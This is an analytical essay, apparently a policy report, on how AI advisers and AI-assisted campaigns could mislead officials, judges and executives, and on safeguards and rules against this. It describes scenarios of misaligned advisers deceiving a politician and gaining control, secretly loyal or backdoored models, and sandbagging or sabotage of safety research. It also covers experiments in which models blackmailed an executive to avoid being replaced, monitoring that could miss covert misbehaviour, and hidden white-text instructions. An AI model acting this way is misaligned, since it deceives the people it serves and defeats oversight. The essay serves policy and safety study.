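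One careful person's refusal is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well such pressure works in general. People had already used a similar method successfully against XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. In 2022 several accounts, which investigators believe were fake, complained that its maintainer was too slow and pushed him to accept help. A contributor who called himself Jia Tan gained his trust, became a co-maintainer and in 2024 added a hidden way into other people's computers. There is no sign that AI was involved. That plan took more than two years, while the agents in AISI's test were active for four days, so the maintainer in 2026 faced a much shorter campaign.

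An engineer discovered the XZ attack because logins had become about half a second slower. If the attackers' code had been faster, the attack might still be undiscovered.

### Why the known cases mislead

Attempts become public for different reasons, and for some methods a failure is much easier to notice than a success.

| Method | How a failure becomes known | How a success becomes known |
|---|---|---|
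| Letters in other people's names | A supposed sender denies writing one | The same way, or the consultant boasts |
| Impersonation to influence a policy | The target becomes suspicious and warns others | The real person happens to contradict the message |
| Payment fraud | An employee reports a strange request | Money is missing |
| Planted text | Researchers test a chatbot | Someone traces an official's claim to its source |

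Suppose impostors try to influence ministers 100 times and succeed 30 times. If ministers report half of the 70 failures, and 5% of the successes become known by accident, the public will hear of 35 failures and one or two successes. The method will seem to work about 4% of the time, when its true success rate is 30%.

Reported cases of fraud can instead overstate how often it works. If thieves try to deceive 1,000 companies and succeed with ten, the public may learn of five of the successes, because a loss of $25 million is hard to hide. Hardly anyone reports a failed scam, so perhaps only five of the 990 failures become known. The fraud would then seem to work half the time, though its true success rate is 1%. The Arup case therefore shows that such a fraud is possible, but not that companies usually fall for it.

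Whether an attempt becomes public also depends on the persuader's aim. The pranksters who called Meloni wanted to embarrass her, so they published the recording. Someone who wanted her to change a policy would have kept the call secret. A consultant looking for clients has a reason to announce a success and even to claim one he didn't achieve, as Klink may have done. Officials have a reason to keep quiet, because admitting that a fake letter or caller influenced them would be humiliating and might give an opponent grounds to challenge the decision.

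Public bodies with open records are also overrepresented in the evidence. Journalists learned about the letters to the air board partly through public records requests, which they could not have used to read a chief executive's messages about a merger. The small number of known attempts to influence executives with AI, apart from theft, is therefore weak evidence that few people try.

None of these incidents involved someone tampering with an AI adviser that an official used, or an AI advocate arguing with an official for weeks under a false name. Such cases may be rare, but they would also be hard to detect, especially those involving advisers. An official who received bad advice from a slanted tool would probably blame the tool's ordinary errors, or never learn that the advice was bad.

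Investigators could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of decisions instead of starting from scandals. If hidden attempts had influenced 5% of an agency's decisions, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though investigators would still have to recognise it. To detect forged letters, they could phone the supposed senders soon after the vote, while people still remember what they sent. To find slanted advice, they would need the official's conversations with the AI tool, which the office may not have kept.

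## Scenarios in which AI advisers mislead governments and companies

No AI adviser is known to have deliberately misled a government, so assessments of the danger have to rely on scenarios. One of the most detailed appears in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author had run tabletop exercises in which participants act out a future with very advanced AI, and thought most participants underestimated how persuasive such systems would be.

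The post concerns AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. No such system exists yet. The post's assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the AI is trying to spread particular falsehoods, its developers can't easily train it to stop, different AI systems work together, and nobody has taken precautions.

### How one lie gets through

In the post's example, a busy politician dismisses an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill. Her state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and her approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping her recover, and from then on she listens when it disagrees with her.

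Later the AI falsely tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month she comes across what looks like confirmation. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves much of his job to his own AI. She reads a think tank report with convincing graphs that appear to show his foreign policy advice has often been wrong, but an AI system fabricated the report. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the very issue he told her to ignore. When she asks her AI adviser for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments available.

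She could believe all this without being gullible. Suppose she initially sees a 5% chance that the man is disloyal, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if he is. Four independent pieces would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, from 1:19 to 81:19, or a probability of 81%. If all four trace back to the same AI, they should count as one piece at most, and the probability should rise only to 14%. But she can't tell from a memo or an email which AI system helped to write it.

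Checking every claim would take a lot of staff time. If an AI adviser makes 20 surprising claims a month and an aide needs three hours to check each one, the office spends 720 hours a year on checking. If only one of the year's 240 claims is a lie, the other 239 checks confirm that the AI was right, and most offices would stop checking long before they reached the lie.

A politician may trust an AI adviser's claims because of everything else it does for her, regardless of what it is claiming. It could also mislead her without saying anything false, by highlighting some evidence and leaving out the rest. People who expect persuasion to look like a salesman's pitch may not be prepared for either.

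Other people may know the truth and try to correct the politician, but the post predicts that they will often fail. The AI sorts what she reads, so a rebuttal may never reach her, and anyone who complains to her in person is one voice against many. The post compares this to the tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe. The comparison is weak because those executives profited from their false belief, while the politician loses a loyal adviser by accepting hers.

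The post claims only that AI could get most people to accept something slightly outside normal opinion, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Even so, the AI's task in the example is difficult, because the accused man can defend himself and the politician has known him for years. It would be easier to convince her of a false statement about a technical standard, since it accuses nobody and nobody has a personal reason to rebut it.

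### Human advisers have agendas too

In the comments, a reader objected that politicians have always had advisers who don't fully share their aims. The reader argued that technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own field and let their politics influence their advice, and that politicians trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. The reader expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to AI on nearly everything. The reader also doubted that developers would let their systems answer the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned, without restrictions. Such restrictions would limit the AI's influence, but would shift some of that influence to the developers.

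The author replied that the argument requires only an AI that has earned trust by being useful and controls much of what the decision maker sees, even if it isn't very skilled at persuasion. A biased human expert could reach only a few decision makers, who would still mostly decide for themselves whether he was right and whom else to ask. An AI that serves as both executive assistant and adviser would take over some of that thinking, because it would summarise the documents and conversations on which a second opinion depends.

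The reader agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to systems this capable, but thought "persuasion" was a strange name for it. The name matters because it can affect what researchers choose to test. They can measure how well a system argues in a 14-minute chat with a stranger, but they would learn little from that about an adviser that has been right for a year and then leaves one document out of a summary.

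The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the decision maker has other advisers. A defence expert who exaggerates a threat usually faces opposition from a finance ministry that doesn't want to pay for the response. A second AI system could also challenge false advice, but only if it noticed the falsehood, had a reason to report it and had access to the politician. According to the post, these conditions probably wouldn't hold. It adds that a politician who saw two AI advisers contradict each other might distrust both, pick a favourite or dismiss the episode as an ordinary mistake.

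This is too pessimistic about second opinions. Even if the politician can't tell which adviser is right, she now knows the question is open, which she didn't in the original example, and she can ask a person to read the original documents.

Another prediction is that people who distrust AI will fall behind those who trust it, because checking takes time. This is plausible for a company racing a competitor, but much less so for a judge, who doesn't lose her post for working more slowly than a colleague.

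A bigger difference from human advisers is that many offices may use the same model. Suppose 100 officials face the same question, each with a different human adviser who has an independent 5% chance of misleading them. On average five officials will be misled, and the chance that a majority will be is practically zero. If all 100 consult one AI system that has a 5% chance of misleading everybody, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 will be misled. A flaw shared by every copy of the model is enough to cause this, even if the copies don't coordinate.

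### When leaders have no time to check

Misleading advice is also harder to catch when events move quickly. If a decision takes a year, journalists, opponents and courts have time to find flaws in an argument. If AI research went a hundred times faster, a committee that met once a month would face more than eight years of progress, at today's pace, at each meeting. Its members could hardly follow events without AI help, and they would have little to check that help against.

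AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race between a fictional American AI company and a close Chinese rival. The American company finds signs that its most capable system, Agent-4, is misaligned, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings, and two members' votes decide between them. The committee votes 6 to 4 to continue in one and 6 to 4 to slow down in the other.

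If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which serves Agent-4's aims. Company leaders come to see Agent-5 as a charismatic and competent colleague, and government leaders see it as an earnest analyst who understands their domestic worries. The few people wary enough to avoid talking to it gradually lose influence. Fear of China helps it gain more autonomy, and people eventually lose control altogether.

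A scenario is not evidence that real leaders would behave this way. AI 2027 adds to the LessWrong post a reason why sensible people might keep taking advice from a system they have reason to distrust, which is that they fear losing to a rival who takes such advice. The committee casts its decisive vote before Agent-5 exists. It chooses to continue mainly because its members fear falling behind, and their deference to the AI follows from that choice. On this account, a government that avoided the race would remove much of the danger, however persuasive the AI was.

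### Advisers with a secret loyalty

An adviser can also mislead its users because somebody built it to. The LessWrong post mentions foreign states that tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the leaders of AI companies a greater risk than foreign adversaries or government officials, because those leaders control training.

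In its main example, a chief executive replaces employees with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. No employee has to take part, so there is nobody to report him. Each generation designs the next to have the same loyalty, until governments and armies are using systems that are secretly loyal to him.

Training an AI adviser to be secretly loyal to an outside party is already partly possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen both the behaviour and its trigger. A secretly loyal adviser in a minister's office would have to recognise, without any such signal, which of many ordinary questions affected the outside party's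 interests.

Forethought's report is mostly about coups, and the systems it describes are far more advanced than today's. A secretly loyal adviser could do something more modest, such as giving fair advice about schools and hospitals but leaving out one good argument whenever a minister asked about regulating its developer. Slanted advice looks like an error of judgment, so the adviser could go on giving it for years, whereas a military robot reveals its loyalty as soon as it attacks its own government.

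An AI system can have a secret loyalty without being misaligned in the usual sense. If developers learned to make AI systems pursue exactly the aims they choose, a secret loyalty would become more dependable. Success in alignment would therefore make the LessWrong scenario less likely but wouldn't protect anyone from a dishonest developer.

AI systems could also be openly loyal to a head of state. As Forethought points out, even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with obedient AI would no longer face refusals, but would also lose the people most likely to notice that the AI's advice was wrong.

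In a less dramatic scenario, an AI adviser misleads its users legally, by favouring advertisers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, warns that people who treat a model as an assistant or colleague may start deferring to it. The effects could be serious if advertising funds the model and its owner sells control over its biases to the highest bidder. A procurement officer who asks such a model to compare suppliers might see an advertiser listed first.

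### What developers conclude about the risk

Some AI companies now assess these dangers themselves. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The full document, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), lists sabotage of decisions within major governments as the last of nine pathways to such harm.

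Anthropic's later reports have mostly kept the pathway involving governments. The February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 included it and, according to NDTV, warned that models that developers or governments use heavily might exploit their position to manipulate decisions. A broader Anthropic risk report that month also assessed Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government customers. The April report on Claude Mythos Preview listed only six pathways and omitted this one, but the August 2026 risk report included it again as the eighth.

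*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside summary of the 186-page August report, identifies the report's most important claim as being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen severe misbehaviour, which is good evidence that there is little of it if models can't hide misbehaviour well, but much weaker evidence if they can.

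Anthropic also argues that it would catch a misbehaving model in time. A model that did harm would probably try many times, many of those attempts would be monitored by Anthropic, and staff would notice at least one and respond. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. If the model tries 30 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. But if it gives slanted advice only once, before an important decision, the chance is 10%.

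That argument covers only reversible harm from use inside Anthropic. For outside customers, who would include governments, Anthropic argues instead that they use its models less than it does, and more conservatively. This may be true today, but will become less so as ministries adopt AI. Monitoring may also work less well on advice than on code, which a reviewer can test by running it.

The summary calls Anthropic's reasoning on deliberate sabotage unsatisfying. Anthropic argues that an insider would struggle to build hidden misalignment into an AI without being noticed, and would be unlikely to want to, because people act in their own interest. But self-interest is what motivates the chief executive in Forethought's example. The argument is more convincing for a hidden disposition to cause general disaster, which benefits nobody, than for one that favours its maker.

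The August report came out before Anthropic had reviewed the transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took most of the unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Those actions left plenty of evidence, so they don't contradict the claim about covert ability, but they weaken the assumption that a model will leave strangers alone unless told otherwise.

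In these reports, "very low" risk refers to the risk of catastrophe, so a model that slanted one ministerial decision in a hundred could still receive that rating. The assessments also leave out most of the ways people could use AI to influence officials. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that the Opus 4.6 assessment looked at what models do largely on their own, without a malicious person directing them, so it doesn't cover a lobbyist who tells a model to mislead a regulator.

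Developers have an interest in finding that their products are safe, and outsiders don't always accept their conclusions. Google DeepMind called severe harm "highly unlikely" in its reports on its Gemini 4 models, but Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling misaligned AI, argued that the reports don't show that the risk of losing control is low.

### Willingness, ability and opportunity

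To mislead a government on purpose, an AI system would need to be inclined to do so, be skilled enough to succeed, and advise a decision-maker who listens to it. Experiments have tested the inclination and the skill separately, mostly in artificial settings.

The best-known tests of willingness involve blackmail. In one, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to invented emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Later in 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in a similar position, with a fictional executive who planned to shut the AI down. Models from every major developer it tested resorted to blackmail at least some of the time.

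These results are evidence against the idea that an AI assistant will always act in the interests of whoever is in charge of it. But the researchers designed the situation so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to protect itself, so the 84% rate can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in a real office. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed the executive in 55% of cases when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 7% when it stated that it was in a test. Tests may therefore understate the problem, or the model may have treated the obviously artificial versions as a game, in which case its behaviour in them is little evidence either way.

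Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion. The executive knows at once that the AI is working against him and can call for help, whereas the adviser in the LessWrong post depends on the politician never finding out. A model could be willing to make a crude threat but incapable of misleading someone through a year of patient, selective advice.

A 2026 study by Google DeepMind mainly tested whether an AI model could manipulate people. More than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India talked with the model about public policy, finance or health, and the researchers had told it to manipulate some of them. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour in these experiments, though its success varied by subject and country. Using manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, more often did not reliably make it more successful.

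That last finding suggests that scanning AI advice for manipulative language may not be enough to protect officials. A system could pass such a scan and still mislead people effectively, especially by leaving out information. The results also may not carry over to a minister choosing between two defence contracts, since success differed between health and finance, and the participants were members of the public who, unlike a minister, had no staff.

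Opportunity is already the most widely met condition, because judges, legislators and civil servants use AI for research and summaries. However, most of them can still do their jobs without it. The LessWrong scenario requires deeper reliance, in which a decision maker gets most of what she reads through one system.

No experiment has found the ability to persuade, the opportunity to do it and an intent to deceive in one system. A model that blackmails a fictional executive may be poor at arguing, and a persuasive model may only be following a researcher's instructions. But ability and opportunity can be enough to cause harm, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. An honest AI adviser might argue persuasively for a wrong answer that nobody can check, such as how much weight a government should give to people who aren't born yet.

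### When bad advice becomes a catastrophe

Governments often get bad advice and usually recover from it. The reader who objected to the LessWrong post asked what an AI could persuade people of that would be catastrophic and that human advisers wouldn't have caused anyway. The author had no particular guess, but suggested that many decisions that each do little harm might together do a great deal. For example, an AI might persuade a politician to dismiss her most sceptical adviser, which would make her easier to deceive later.

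For companies, the most worrying decisions may be about AI itself. Two of the pathways in Anthropic's August report involve a model that undermines safety research, either by quietly making less effort or by active sabotage. An executive who reads the results is then misled, even though the AI never communicated with her directly. She could expose customers to an unsafe system by releasing it because the tests looked clean.

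For bad advice to end in a catastrophe through an accumulation of decisions like these, several things have to go wrong together.

| Assumption | What would happen if it were false |
|---|---|
| The system pushes many decisions in the same direction | Its errors would partly cancel out |
| Its developer and users don't notice | Someone would correct or withdraw it |
| Decision makers rarely consult independent sources | Aides or rivals would catch some of the falsehoods |
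| Many important offices rely on the same system | The damage would mostly stay in one place |
| Nobody can reverse the effects | A later government or court could repair them |

A single decision based on false AI advice could cause a catastrophe, even if no other government used the same system. For example, a president could launch nuclear weapons. Such decisions are rare, however, and they usually attract more scrutiny than routine regulations, such as a rule on water heaters.

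The five assumptions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities would understate the chance that all five are true. An intense race to build advanced AI, for example, would make officials rush, push many offices towards the same leading system and leave developers less time for testing. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a race, and each assumption has a 90% chance of being true if it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If the assumptions are otherwise independent, each has a 50% chance overall, and all five are true about 30% of the time. If they were fully independent, with the same 50% chance each, all five would be true about 3% of the time. These figures illustrate how much a shared cause could matter and are not forecasts.

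The best-known numerical estimate of the danger is in *Risks from AI persuasion*, where Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as great a threat as standard alignment failure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes the standard worry that people will build agents much more intelligent than themselves, that the agents' objectives will turn out to be wrong, and that the agents will have reason to seek power over humans because power helps with almost any objective.

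Barnes's figure covers only persuasion as a problem separate from alignment, so it doesn't show that misleading advisers are a minor concern. Barnes added that about a quarter of the standard failures might involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception. If the chance of a standard failure were 10%, persuasion on its own would pose a risk of about 1%, and there would be a further 2.5% chance of a standard failure involving society-wide persuasion. The adviser in the LessWrong post is a misaligned system that uses trust to gain influence, so it belongs mostly to the second category of risk, and the tenfold discount doesn't apply to it.

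The estimate also dates from 2021, when the best language models were far weaker. Barnes gave a 30% chance that AI assistants would win people's trust on questions they couldn't check at least a year before any AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes called this and similar figures "very made-up numbers". The order matters because an AI that can plan that far ahead would have other tools besides persuasion. If it can break into computers or run a company, it may not need to convince a minister.

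## Rules and safeguards, and whether they work

Researchers have tested few of the safeguards against AI persuasion, and have rarely tested those on officials. Each safeguard also blocks only some of the four routes to a decision maker. For example, checking who sent a letter does not protect against a slanted AI adviser.

### Checking the sender

An office can ask the supposed author of a letter to confirm it. Britain's parliamentary petitions site uses a similar check, counting a signature only after the person has given a postcode and clicked a link in an email. This stops a campaign that uses real people's names but can't open their inboxes. Someone could still invent people and create email accounts for them, so an office would also need to check names against a list of residents.

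Requiring senders to confirm their letters by clicking a link also excludes some genuine letters. Suppose an office receives 100 genuine letters and 100 forged ones, and the link stops 90 of the forgeries, but 30 of the genuine senders never click it. The genuine share rises from 50% to 88%, but the office ignores 30 constituents. In Los Angeles, only five of 172 supposed senders answered the air agency's emails, so discarding every unconfirmed letter could have discarded nearly all of them, real or not. Phoning a random sample of senders before the vote would be fairer. If an agency reaches 100 senders and none denies writing, the share of forgeries is probably below 3%, provided the people it couldn't reach are similar.

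Neither check would catch the letters to California's attorney general about the Paramount merger, because real people sent those.

An office can check a call by hanging up and ringing back on a number it already has, which works however good the fake voice is. The Arup employee uncovered the fraud only when he contacted head office himself. But an aide might not be willing to hang up on a caller who sounds like an impatient foreign minister.

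### Labelling messages as AI-generated

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. This would bar an AI advocate from posing as a think tank's analyst, but it might be just as convincing even when people know it is an AI.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 American adults read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no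 label, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 2.0, so it is unlikely to have removed more than a fifth of the effect. About 95% of the participants who saw the label believed it.

Older participants reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. This could matter because judges and legislators tend to be older than survey volunteers, but the researchers examined five characteristics, and the result for age was only just significant.

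The experiment used little-discussed policies on which few people had firm views, and the word "expert" may have made the AI sound impressive. It also didn't test disclosing who paid for the message, which is probably what an official most needs to know. A regulator might discount an analysis much more after learning that a gas company had commissioned it than after learning that GPT-4o had written it.

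Labels could also help with letter campaigns, even without making any argument less persuasive. If 20,000 letters each carried a label saying that a campaign's software had drafted it, a board could better judge how many people had cared enough to write their own.

### What lobbying registers miss

Lobbying registers are meant to show who is paying for lobbying, but the laws behind them are written as if all lobbyists were people. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays, who makes more than one lobbying contact and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. An AI system isn't an individual, and an employee could use one to set up conversations with every member of Congress in an afternoon, which would take far less than a fifth of her time. The Act also doesn't require anyone to report the cost of getting members of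 the public to write to officials, which is the service CiviClick's clients pay for.

The UK's statutory register is even narrower. It covers only consultants who personally contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of a client, so a company that used its own AI system to lobby them would not have to register.

Governments could close these gaps by requiring whoever pays for an AI advocate to register it, however few hours their staff spend on it. A hostile state would ignore this rule. The rule also would not cover a developer whose assistant gives an official slanted answers about AI regulation, because the official started the conversation and nobody paid for the contact.

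### Court rules for AI advisers

Courts have tried to protect judges from bad AI advice mainly by telling them to check it. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says judges "must always read the underlying documents". It accepts AI summaries if the judge checks them, and advises against using AI for legal analysis or to find law the judge can't verify. It also warns about "white text", which a person can't see on the page but an AI tool will read. A lawyer could use it to hide an instruction to favour her client.

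A judge who has read both briefs may notice that a summary left out one side's best point, so the reading rule is a good defence if judges follow it. But it removes much of the reason for wanting a summary, and a judge with a heavy caseload will be tempted to skip the reading. The guidance also lists prioritising emails among the useful tasks for AI, and careful reading won't help if the judge never gets to a message the tool ranked low.

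US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on July 31, 2025. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that the guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that they verify all its output, and urges "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. Novel questions deserve extra care because existing law gives the judge less help and her answer may bind later cases.

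A written rule is weaker than a check that someone carries out. *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) says that the two federal judges who withdrew faulty rulings that July had a review process, but that their drafts skipped it. The parties usually wouldn't know to look for AI errors either, because the American guidance leaves it to users to consider whether to disclose AI use, and English judges have no general duty to describe the research behind a judgment.

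New York's state courts limit which AI models judges and staff may use, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*. The value of an approved list depends on how well the models are tested. Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who uses AI to prepare for hearings, called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting such tools in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*.

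Training has come closer to being tested. In the Pakistani trial, judges who took the JudgeGPT course asked fewer open legal questions but sent about four times as many prompts as other judges with access. Even if the course had halved the risk in each prompt, their total risk would still have been about twice that of the other judges.

### Rules for ministries and legislatures

Rules for legislators' and civil servants' offices often start with confidentiality. In 2023 the US House of Representatives allowed its offices to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only with non-sensitive data. It banned Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 over fears of leaks, then bought licences for it the next year. These precautions don't prevent a secure tool from giving slanted advice. The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages, but leaves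 each department to decide how much checking that requires.

Confidentiality rules can make slant harder to detect. English judges are supposed to switch off the chat history in public chatbots, after which the company should delete the conversations within 30 days. This protects the parties' secrets but destroys the evidence an auditor would need. Offices could avoid this problem by using tools that keep a sealed record on their own systems.

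Such records are most useful to large institutions. If an AI adviser favoured landlords in 55% of evenly balanced tenancy disputes, an auditor would need about 780 of those disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. A national court system has that many cases, but a minister seeking advice on a single merger does not.

### Second opinions

Decision makers can also consult someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer. The Nvidia forecasting experiment is the closest test with executives, but nobody in it consulted both ChatGPT and colleagues, so it doesn't show that colleagues can correct a chatbot.

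Experiments on debate come closer to testing whether an opponent helps. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people hard questions about a text they couldn't read. People answered 74% correctly when one expert who had read the text argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time, and 84% when two experts argued for opposite answers. Akbir Khan and colleagues later used AI debaters, and people answered 88% correctly, compared with 60% without help.

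The people judging these debates weren't officials, and they could find the answer to every question in the text, unlike the question of whether a merger is in the public interest. Still, hearing from a single expert is close to a minister's situation with one AI adviser, so the comparison supports letting somebody argue the other side before she decides.

Asking several AI models is cheaper than asking several people, but the models may make the same mistake. Developers train them on much of the same internet text and sometimes train one model on another's output. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

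Suppose a minister has three advisers who each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in 1,000 questions. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared cause, all three will be wrong together about once in 20, and the minister will probably take their agreement as confirmation.

Planted text can make chatbots agree even when their models are very different. Three chatbots that search the web for an obscure technical standard may all find the same page. An aide can ask each for its sources and count the original documents behind them, which is a better measure of support than the number of chatbots that agree.

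Court systems face the same problem on a larger scale. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool, describes Chinese courts using a national system that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. US courts have no central programme and experiment locally. A shared system makes rulings more consistent, but one flaw in it can affect every court. US courts are less exposed to this risk, unless most of them end up buying from the same few companies.

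### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It has been enforceable since February 2, 2025 (CMS, 2026).

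The ban could apply to an AI system that impersonates a minister's colleague, but not to one that makes an honest argument, however persuasive. An AI adviser that quietly leaves out one consideration is a less clear case, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the omission changed the decision, especially if the minister never noticed it.

The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them and guard against automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Courts that use them must keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

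These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says that national authorities, rather than the EU's AI Office, will supervise AI systems used in courts.

Systems intended to influence how people vote in elections and referendums are also high-risk, but the wording doesn't cover a legislator's vote on a bill. An AI adviser for a minister, a member of parliament or a chief executive is not high-risk merely because of who uses it. A general chatbot that a judge uses on her own initiative may not be high-risk either, because the classification depends on a system's intended purpose.

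### What AI developers measure

OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk, but dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions at the level of society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk.

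The subject has since returned in documents written for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. Anthropic's compliance framework seems to have gained the same category later, since Anthropic mentioned it when describing the framework in July 2026 but not in December 2025.

| Developer | Treatment of manipulation | Threshold |
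|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers campaigns to sway public opinion or elections; prefers monitoring after release to testing before it | None yet, though cyber and weapons risks have three tiers |
| Google DeepMind | Covers misuse of models to change beliefs and behaviour in "high stakes contexts"; tests models on people | One, marked exploratory |
| Anthropic | Included in its compliance framework but not in its voluntary safety policy | None in the voluntary policy |

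Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The threshold applies mainly to systems inside AI companies for now, but Anthropic expects that it may later apply to systems used in government. It would then cover an AI adviser with its own aims, but still not a lobbyist who tells an obedient model to mislead a regulator.

OpenAI prefers monitoring, which makes sense for a propaganda campaign with hundreds of accounts. Monitoring is less suited to elite persuasion, because one person asking for help with a letter to one senator looks like ordinary office work.

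The harm thresholds also fit persuasion of officials poorly. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The air agency's staff in Los Angeles thought their rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths, so swinging that vote could have led to far more than 50 deaths. But those deaths would have been spread over years, and a vote might not count as an incident.

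Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversation, enough to cause severe harm. King's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026) reports that in the company's tests on the public, success in one subject, such as investing, did not predict success in another, such as dietary supplements.

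DeepMind's account of its studies mentions no officials or experts among the participants, and the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks do not call for testing on such people either. But DeepMind has published its test materials, so a ministry or court could run the same studies on its own staff.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

An independent review is more likely to be worth its cost when the decision is a major one. Suppose a single official makes the decision, and an attempt to influence that official would raise the chance of a mistake by 10 percentage points. A review costs $5,000 and halves that effect. If a mistake would cost the public $1 billion, the review saves an expected $50 million whenever someone makes such an attempt, so it pays for itself if that happens more than once in 10,000 decisions. If a mistake would cost $100,000, the review only breaks even when somebody tries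 to influence every decision.

Checking also causes delays. British civil servants estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day, so an hour of checking would use up more than two days' savings. In Pakistan's overloaded courts, a rule that made judges check everything twice would keep many people waiting longer for a ruling. Reserving the second check for close cases and those likely to set a precedent would make more sense.

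Restrictions on using AI for advocacy can hurt people with the fewest alternatives. OpenAI relies on its terms of service to limit the use of its models for lobbying, according to I-COM's *OpenAI: Manipulation/disinformation no longer a 'critical' safety risk*. A tenants' group that loses access to a chatbot may have nobody else to draft its submission, whereas a gas company can hire a lobbyist instead. The tenants would also be hurt if officials responded to fake letters by ignoring all letters.

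Developers could also make AI advisers safer by training them to give every side equal space, or never to recommend a policy. But an official who asked about an unsafe bridge would then get a balanced discussion instead of a clear warning. This would do the most harm in small town halls that have no engineer to ask.
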